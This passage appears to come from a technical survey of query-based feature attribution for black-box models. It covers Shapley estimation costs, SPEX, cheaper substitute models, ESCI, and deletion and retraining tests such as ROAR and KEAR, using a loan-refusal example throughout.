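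$$\frac1m\left(M^2+\frac Vr\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of masks, $M^2$ is the average squared value after subtracting a constant, and $V$ is the average of $q(1-q)$. With a budget of $B=mr$ calls, this equals $(rM^2+V)/B$, which is smallest when $r=1$. If $q$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across masks, then $M^2=0.04$ and $V=0.21$. Running 5,000 different masks once each then gives about 2.4 times less variance than running 500 masks ten times each. Repeats make more sense if the provider charges for the prompt only once when it returns several responses, or if there are few masks to choose from.

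Temperature controls the randomness of the model's word choices. Setting it to zero removes most of this noise but changes what the scores explain. An answer the model would normally give 51% of the time then counts the same as one it would give 99% of the time.

Random responses can also break completeness. The exact Shapley formula uses each coalition's value in several marginal contributions, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that these values no longer cancel if a program requests a new response each time. The scores then generally don't add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Storing and reusing one value per coalition restores completeness and reduces the number of calls from $d\,2^d$ to $2^d$, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features.

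However, stored values can still be inaccurate, and Naudot and colleagues warn that storing them can make the model seem less random than it is. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer at random, whatever the prompt. All ten features have a true score of zero, but scores computed from 1,024 stored answers have a standard error of 0.11. About 86% of the variance in a feature's score comes from four masks: the empty one, the full one, the one with only that feature and the one with everything else. The ten features have 22 such masks in total. Running each one nine more times takes 198 extra calls and reduces the standard error to 0.05.

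### Tokens, words, sentences or passages

Suppose a prompt contains a question and ten retrieved passages, each with six sentences of 20 words. The explainer would normally leave the question and instructions unmasked, because a response to a prompt without a question reveals little about the passages. The choice of unit then determines both the number of features and how natural the masked prompts are:

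| Unit | Features $d$ | Masks per feature with 500 masks | Typical masked prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | about 1,600 | 0.3 | contains broken words |
| Word | 1,200 | 0.4 | ungrammatical, and may reverse a meaning |
| Sentence | 60 | 8 | grammatical, but may lack what "she" or "this" refers to |
| Passage | 10 | 50 | what a search could have returned |

With passages as features, the explainer can query all 1,024 coalitions. With words, 500 masks aren't enough to determine a unique linear fit, and the scores partly reflect how the model handles damaged text. But as with image regions, attributions to larger units are less detailed.

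Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine the levels in their framework, MExGen, which scores large units first, then divides selected ones, such as the highest-scoring sentences, into phrases or words. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of units, for example at ten per unit. Dividing only selected units reduces the number of queries, but the procedure may never examine words whose strong effects cancel within a sentence, because that sentence can have a low score. In the user study, practitioners showed no significant preference between sentence-level and mixed-level explanations.

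CafGa instead lets users choose which units of text to score. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who didn't want raw meat. The highest-scoring sentences mentioned the customer's dislike and the restaurant's only dish, steak tartare. After the user made separate units of phrases such as "signature and only dish", CafGa's fidelity score, which is based on deletion and insertion tests, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

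The evidence does not establish Boyle and colleagues' conclusion that the model reasoned correctly. The fidelity score counts how many words have to change, so isolating a short decisive phrase can raise it even if the model processes the text exactly as before. The phrases mattered to the answer, but their scores don't show how the model combined them.

Precise units can also require many API calls. The standard KernelSHAP settings that CafGa adopts allow up to $2d+2048$ masks, so 30 phrases with ten responses per mask can require up to 21,080 calls. The interactive version therefore limits the number of masks to what the API can answer in a reasonable time.

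### SPEX: finding a few interactions among 1,000 features

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which Kang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, handles prompts with about 1,000 features. It assumes that a small number of interactions largely determine the output, and it looks for them without testing every combination. SPEX writes the value function as

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

Each Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ measures the joint effect of a set of features $T$. There are $2^d$ coefficients, but SPEX needs to find only the large ones:

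1. Choose three random sets of 256 masks and query the model on them. A Fourier transform of each set's outputs gives 256 sums, and every coefficient contributes to exactly one sum per set.
2. Query copies of each set with certain features' switches flipped. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the flipped features.
3. Where one large coefficient dominates a sum, use the pattern of signs to identify $T$. The flips follow an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs don't prevent this.
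4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other sums, and look for more.

With the published settings, this takes about $3\cdot2^8\cdot5\log_2 d$ queries for $d$ features, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features. Going from 100 features to 1,000 increases the number of queries by only half.

The coefficients also give the Shapley values. The term for $T$ changes by −2 between the empty and full coalitions if $T$ has an odd number of features, and by 0 if it has an even number. Its features play identical roles, so they share the change equally:

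$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For the review "not good", the coefficients are 0.25 for "not", −0.05 for "good" and −0.15 for the pair. The formula gives the same Shapley values as before, −0.5 for "not" and 0.1 for "good", and the pair's coefficient doesn't affect them.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on questions about long texts. It reproduced the models' outputs on new random masks up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. In one 128-sentence example, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

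Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the words "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". They suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since masking words can't show what the model learned in training.

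The surrogate fits well on random masks, but it could be much less accurate when only a few words are missing. Each random mask keeps about half the features, so with 1,000 words, nearly every test prompt keeps between 450 and 550 of them. The Shapley value also depends on the coalition sizes that these masks leave untested.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries about tenfold by fitting boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They noticed that important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones, so if three words have a strong joint effect, pairs of them usually do too. On average, more than 80% of the sets obtained by removing one feature from an important interaction were also important. Trees find such interactions efficiently because they add one feature at a time.

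SPEX and ProxySPEX both fit a surrogate to the queried model's outputs on masked versions of the prompt. An explainer can therefore check the surrogate against the model's outputs on new masks, and a good fit is evidence about the model itself.

### Explaining an expensive model through a cheaper one

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (ACL 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues send the masked prompts to a cheaper language model instead. At the GPT-4o price they list, $2.50 per million input tokens, one SPEX explanation of a 1,000-word prompt would cost about $125. Small open models can run on a consumer graphics card with no API charge.

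The procedure first checks whether the cheaper model is a suitable substitute for a whole task:

1. Sample inputs for which both models give the same answer.
2. Explain each input twice with LIME or KernelSHAP, querying the expensive model for one explanation and the cheaper model for the other.
3. Measure each explanation's fidelity, which is how often its linear surrogate predicts the expensive model's answers to masked prompts.
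4. Subtract 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own explanation from the fidelity of the cheaper model's explanation.
5. Accept the cheaper model once a 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely above zero. Reject it if the interval lies entirely below zero, or if the result is still unclear after 50 inputs.

After that, the procedure still checks whether the two models give the same answer for each new input. If they do, the user gets the cheaper model's explanation. If not, the procedure queries the expensive model for one.

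The study covered 12 language models and three main tasks: classifying the sentiment of 2,210 sentences, answering 1,321 multiple-choice questions and writing short answers to 200 questions. Each explanation used 1,000 masks. On average, 98.9% of the accepted substitutes actually met the 90% threshold. For GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers, LIME explanations computed from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model had a fidelity of 80.8%, compared with 88.0% for those computed from GPT-4o itself.

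The paper reports an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o, which matches the results that count locally run models as free. With paid access to the cheaper models, the best substitutes save about 87% on average. The saving is smallest for multiple-choice questions, at 79%.

Meeting the fidelity threshold doesn't guarantee similar attributions. Suppose GPT-4o gives the same answer to 85% of the masked prompts, and its own explanation predicts 92% of its answers, which sets the threshold at 82.8%. An explanation that gave every feature a score of zero and always predicted that common answer would pass with 85%. A stricter test would compare the scores themselves, or measure how much each explanation improves on always predicting the common answer.

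An experiment on shortening prompts gives better evidence that the substitutes' scores are useful. Liu, Yu and colleagues removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, lowest-scoring first, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own scores, 55% using a cheaper model's scores and 46% in random order. The cheaper model's scores gave about two thirds of the improvement over random order that GPT-4o's own scores gave.

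That can save money, but it isn't enough for an audit, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons, as with the credit models that read separate databases with identical contents. If a cheaper model ignores an applicant's postcode, an explanation of that model can't establish that the lender's model ignores it too.

An explainer could instead use the cheaper model as a control variate. It would estimate that model's Shapley values from many queries, then correct them using a smaller number of masks sent to both models. The corrected scores would describe the expensive model.

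### Sentence-level attribution with an energy-based surrogate

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) introduces ESCI, a method that produces explanations without any new API calls. ESCI trains two small networks on prompts and responses collected from the target model.

The first network is an energy-based model, which assigns a low number to a prompt and response that belong together and a high number to a mismatched pair. It learns from real pairs, responses by people or other models, and pairs assembled from parts of different conversations. The second network takes a prompt, a response and one sentence from the response. It learns to select a few prompt sentences that fit that sentence well, while the remaining prompt sentences fit it badly.

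Collecting ESCI's training data takes 20,000 queries. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with LIME at 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. But their prompts average about 15 sentences. At ten queries per sentence, LIME would need only 150 queries per prompt, and ESCI would need fewer in total only after about 133 prompts.

To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, then scored how well each new text preserved the chosen sentence. The table shows the score with the selected facts minus the score with the others, so higher is better. The three scores measure whether the new text logically implied the sentence, how similar the closest sentence in the new text was to it, and how likely the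 model was to produce the original sentence.

| Method | Llama, implication | Llama, similarity | Llama, likelihood | Gemma, implication | Gemma, similarity | Gemma, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text output only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Text matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
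| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

ESCI clearly beats random selection, but LIME beats ESCI in every column. Selecting facts whose wording resembles the chosen sentence also beats ESCI in four of the six columns. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the large gaps in similarity and likelihood to shared wording. They treat implication as the most reliable measure, and LIME is slightly ahead on that measure too.

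ESCI's weaker results are understandable, because its basic training includes no examples of how the target model responds when part of a prompt is missing. Its networks learn which prompt sentences usually accompany which response sentences, but a prompt sentence can be relevant to a response without having influenced it. An optional training step queries the target model with masked prompts, which requires more API calls. ESCI also has to be trained separately for each model and task, so it best suits someone who needs quick explanations for many similar prompts and can check a sample of the explanations by querying the model directly.

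## Testing attribution scores and what they can show

Attribution scores may be poor estimates of the exact Shapley values, which a researcher can check on a model small enough for exact computation. Even the exact values may be the wrong quantity for the user's question, and extra queries would not fix that. Most published tests remove or keep the top-ranked features and record how the model's output or accuracy changes, which does not directly measure either problem.

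### Exact scores that answer the wrong question

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of a refused loan. A short credit history and high utilization (using most of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The baseline Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries.

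A notice that lists the two highest-scoring factors would include delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization entry alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of those two. If the utilization entry were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

Now suppose the model adds the 4 if either history or utilization is bad. Both factors still have a Shapley value of 2, but correcting only one doesn't change the output. Someone who sees only the scores can't distinguish this model from the previous one, where correcting utilization changes the output by 4.

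An estimator that doubled every score would have a large error but still rank the features correctly, which is enough for someone who only wants to know which scores are highest.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests such as AOPC, which Cai and Wunder used for GEEX, remove the highest-scoring features first and average the fall in the output. Samek and colleagues formalised this approach in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015).

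The loan example shows how it works. Let the output be the log odds above the baseline, which start at 9.5, and let removing a factor reset it to its baseline value:

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries, utilization, history (Shapley order) | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Utilization, delinquency, inquiries, history | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
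| Average over all orders | 9.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the output has fallen by a total of 3, 5.5, 9.5 and 9.5 after the four steps. The average is 6.875, or 72% of 9.5. Removing features in the order of their exact Shapley values scores only slightly better here than a random order, and worse than an order that starts with utilization. This is because a deletion test starts from the complete input, where removing utilization has its full effect of 4. The Shapley value of utilization also averages in the coalitions where it has no effect, which makes it smaller than 4.

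Samek and colleagues also proposed a test that reverses this result. It adds a second run that removes the lowest-ranked features first, and measures the area between the two curves. A good ranking should make the output fall slowly in the second run. By this measure the Shapley order scores 0.09 and the order that starts with utilization scores 0.01. Both orders rank history last, so both second runs remove it first, which lowers the output by 4. The Shapley run removes utilization next, which has no effect once history is gone, while the other run removes inquiries, which lowers the output by another 2.5.

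Shanklin and colleagues call such reversals rank non-equivalence. They prove that it affects every pair among three popular measures: how well the scores predict changes in the output, how well the top features alone preserve it, and how much removing them lowers it. A high AOPC therefore shows that the output falls quickly when the tester removes features in ranked order using one particular method. It is weak evidence that the scores are close to Shapley values or that they would help a particular user.

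### Removing features and retraining

Deletion tests give the classifier unfamiliar pictures, and that alone may make its confidence collapse, whichever pixels are missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first classifier failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

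Their own test, ROAR (remove and retrain), avoids this problem:

1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top half, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, then do the same for other percentages of pixels.

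Removing the top-ranked features should reduce accuracy more when the scores are better. Hooker and colleagues checked this with 16 artificial features, only four of which were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Under ROAR, which retrains the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to disappear. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good even though it was the worst possible.

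Plain gradients and IG did poorly. On all three image datasets, removing the pixels they chose reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. Only two variants clearly beat random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a separate ROAR test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It included IG and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. When either method chose the pixels to remove, accuracy held up until 70% of them were gone.

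However, ROAR can give a correct explanation a poor score. The lender described earlier has two databases that always agree and a model that reads only the first. An explanation that gives the first database all the credit is right. But if a tester removes that entry and retrains, the new model learns to read the second database and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect. They test several percentages of features removed, hoping to see a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone.

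Someone with only query access can run a deletion test but not ROAR, which requires the training data and retraining the model repeatedly. Even researchers who own the model would need a lot of computation to run ROAR on a query-only explainer. At the 5,000 queries per image that Cai and Wunder allowed, scoring ImageNet's 1.33 million training and test images would take about 6.7 billion queries.

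### How negative scores distort ROAR

Cai and colleagues argue in their retraining study (AAAI 2026) that ROAR treats signed scores unfairly. GEFA's three authors are among the study's four. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes those with large negative scores last. A negative score means that a feature lowered the probability of the class in question, but the feature can still be highly informative.

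Suppose 100 handwritten sevens and 300 ones contain a certain vertical stroke. In the ones, the stroke has a positive score, so ROAR removes it. In the sevens, it is evidence for the wrong answer, "one", so it has a negative score and stays. The removal raises the share of sevens among images with the stroke from a quarter to 100%. A new network trained on the altered images can learn that the stroke indicates a seven, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR rates the explainer poorly even though its signs were correct.

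Such a leftover feature doesn't always become more informative about the class, although Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. Their proof uses an approximation that is only reliable if the test removes the feature from a small share of the images. For example, in a dataset with three classes of 100 images each, a feature might appear in two images of class A, all of class B and none of class C. Before the removal, an image without the feature has a 49% chance of belonging to class A and an image with it has a 2% chance. Afterwards the feature remains in only two images, so it barely helps predict the class of the other 298. The distortion is real, but its size depends on how the classes share features.

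Negative scores on the object itself don't prove that an explanation is bad, because a feature that supports the correct class can still have a negative score. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. If two classes start with equal raw scores, and a feature adds 1 to the correct class's score but 2 to the other's, the probability of the correct class falls from 50% to 27%.

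The original ROAR results partly support this account. Squaring removes the signs, and when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods, the methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. But SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than squaring alone, so the signs can't explain all of the differences.

### Keeping the top features instead

Cai and colleagues' main remedy is a test called KEAR (keep and retrain), which keeps the highest-scoring features, removes the rest, and retrains the model. If the explainer is good, the retrained model should have high accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had tried the same idea and found that it hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR only seemed to distinguish the methods better because the comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones.

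They compared three gradient methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy is better for ROAR and higher is better for KEAR.

| Method | ROAR, MNIST | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, STL-10 | KEAR, MNIST | KEAR, CIFAR-10 | KEAR, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
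| Plain gradient | 88.9 | 74.1 | 62.2 | 94.4 | 72.6 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 97.3 | 83.5 | 62.7 |
| IG | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |

Every method does worse than random under ROAR and better than random under KEAR, and IG has the highest KEAR accuracy on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues point out that this ranking matches what theory predicts. Using that match to support KEAR is partly circular, because the test is meant to find out whether the methods with the best theory also work best.

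The table also shows that the sign of a score is not always useful. On CIFAR-10, the 10% of pixels with the lowest plain-gradient scores give 74.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 10% with the highest scores.

Another weakness of both tests is that a new network can learn from the positions of the gaps. An explainer that always kept the top left corner for cats and the bottom right corner for dogs would do very well under KEAR, even though its scores would have nothing to do with how the original model works.

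Fine-tuning the explained model, instead of training a new one, keeps the test closer to the model the user asked about. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) does this with 20% of the training data. KAFT-C uses 10% of the data and updates only the final classification layer, which probably limits how much the network can learn from the gaps. On the three small datasets, both versions again ranked IG first.

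The reported 100-fold speed-up of KAFT-C over KEAR comes from using a tenth of the data for a tenth of the training passes. In the experiments on small datasets, the number of passes fell from 30, 80 and 300 to 10, so the same calculation gives 30-, 80- and 300-fold speed-ups. The number of images that need explanations falls by less than a factor of ten, because the test images still need them. With a query-only explainer that uses 5,000 queries per image, running the test on ImageNet would still take about 890 million queries.

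For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined KAFT-C with a version that removes the features with the largest scores, whatever their sign. The gap between the two accuracies, across removal percentages from 10% to 90%, should be large for a good explainer and zero for random scores:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed IG | 30.07 | 30.05 |
| IG | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
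| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |

All six methods use exact gradients. The study didn't test GEEX, GEFA or any other query-only explainer, so it can't show how they rank. The first row is still relevant to GEEX because Smoothed IG averages gradients at noisy points along IG's path, the same quantity that GEEX estimates from queries. Smoothed IG's large lead over IG supports the idea that noise helped GEEX beat exact IG on small images.

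### Questions that the scores can't answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study users who want to know how the model behaves near the explicand. An applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, or a doctor may ask whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In both cases, the user has to choose between two possible answers using only the attribution scores.

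Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that in a purely additive model, each feature gets the score that its own term would get in a model without the others. IG and SHAP have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black picture normally does.
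- The class of possible models is rich enough to include both kinds of behaviour near the explicand, each combined with many different piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, no rule for turning scores into answers can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to detect one kind of behaviour with 80% probability, its guaranteed probability of detecting the other is at most 20%.

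Attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity can't reliably show whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near the explicand. Consider a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an explicand of 1. By completeness, the score is $f(1)-f(0)$. Suppose the output rises near 1 and $f(1)=1$. Then $f(0)$ can still be anything, because the curve can take any shape further away. The score is 0 if $f(0)=1$ and −2 if $f(0)=3$. A model whose output falls near 1 can have the same scores. Any rule based on the score must treat the two models alike, so it can't be reliable for both. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

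A positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature's value raises the output, and the output can still depend on a feature whose score is zero. A better estimator wouldn't help, because the scores in this proof are already exact.

The theorem applies to guarantees that must hold for every model in the class, so a user who knows that the model is nearly linear can learn much more from the scores. To test whether the problem is more than a rare worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every test, IG and SHAP were close to guessing, both at predicting the direction of change and at finding the features that the output was sensitive to. For image data, the SHAP scores were rough approximations based on blocks of pixels, so those results are weaker evidence about exact Shapley values.

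On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing, probably because they measure how the model behaves near the explicand. LIME, which needs only queries, used slightly noisy copies of the explicand in this test instead of masks. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

Querying the model directly is more reliable than relying on attribution scores. An applicant who wants to know whether an extra 5,000 dollars of income would change the decision can submit the same file with the higher income. To check whether any smaller increase would also change it, the applicant can submit several amounts up to 5,000 dollars. If a tenth of that range would change the decision, 22 amounts drawn uniformly at random have about a 90% chance of including one that does.

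Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of search works whenever there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5%, in any combination, can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 queries, the search detects this with over 90% probability and no false alarms. Their formula gives only five queries for one pixel changed alone, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. Direct queries are therefore best for testing a few specific changes, which the user must choose in advance.

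### Are the axioms too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, criticise the axioms for forcing different methods to give similar scores. They consider methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy property (which they call sensitivity). If the model is linear, these axioms require the score of each feature $i$ to be its slope times $x_i-x_i'$.

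For a smooth model, Taimeskhanov and Garreau replace $f$ with its linear approximation and treat the rest as a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes to a method's scores, the remainder's contribution is at most proportional to the number of features times the model's maximum curvature. When the curvature is small, all such methods therefore give scores close to the gradient times the input. They consider this a problem because the gradient times the input has known faults, such as highlighting edges in an image whether or not the classifier relies on them.

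The argument is much weaker for models with strong curvature. In the running example, $f=2x_1+4x_2x_3^2$, multiplying the gradient at the explicand by the input gives (2, 4, 8), whereas IG gives (2, 4/3, 8/3) and the Shapley values are (2, 2, 2). Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to networks with kinks by smoothing them slightly. But the bound grows without limit as the smoothing is reduced, because the curvature at each kink increases.

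This criticism is compatible with the impossibility theorems. Methods that satisfy the axioms can differ only slightly on a nearly linear model, but if the model could be almost any network, the axioms allow very different models to have the same scores.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping only linearity and the condition that similar models get similar scores. They first choose the scores for models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They then approximate any continuous model by a weighted sum of these simple models and add up their scores with the same weights. Every score is then a weighted integral of the model's outputs, where the weights can be negative.

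One natural choice of weights fixes feature $i$ at its explicand value and averages the output over all values of the other features. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the three features in the running example get scores of 8/3, 7/3 and 3. These add up to 8, although the output rises by only 6, and a fourth feature that the model ignored would get 5/3. Like RISE scores, these scores are average outputs, so a user can estimate them from queries but can't read them as contributions. The framework allows many more methods, but the user has to choose the weights.

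### Scores as shares of a difference

Supporters of Shapley values can accept the impossibility theorems and reply that the scores serve a different purpose. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) states its aim as dividing the difference between the model's output and a reference output among the features. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of financial texts, similarly justifies baseline Shapley values as fair allocations that follow from the axioms. This aim does not include measuring how the output would respond to a small change in one feature.

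The loan example shows why someone might want such a division. Correcting each factor alone would lower the log odds by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. These reductions add up to 13.5, although the applicant is only 9.5 above the baseline, because the sum includes the joint effect of history and utilization twice. The Shapley values include it only once, which is useful when the total needs explaining, as when a bank divides a forecasting gap among its component models.

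It is less clear whether a refused applicant needs the model's output divided among the features. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons in refusal notices by their baseline Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues compare this proposal with the official interpretation of the US rules, under which the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The rules don't define the main reasons as those with the largest shares, and the notices are partly meant to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

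They also find that the purpose of the notice is relevant to the choice of baseline. The illustration in the Wells Fargo proposal uses a strong applicant as the baseline, with each feature at a favourable 75th percentile. An applicant who only just qualified would be a better baseline for explaining why someone fell short, and the proposed method allows that choice.

But correcting one factor at a time isn't always a better guide than the Shapley values. In the version of the loan model where either a bad history or bad utilization is enough to add the 4, a notice based only on such corrections would mention neither factor.
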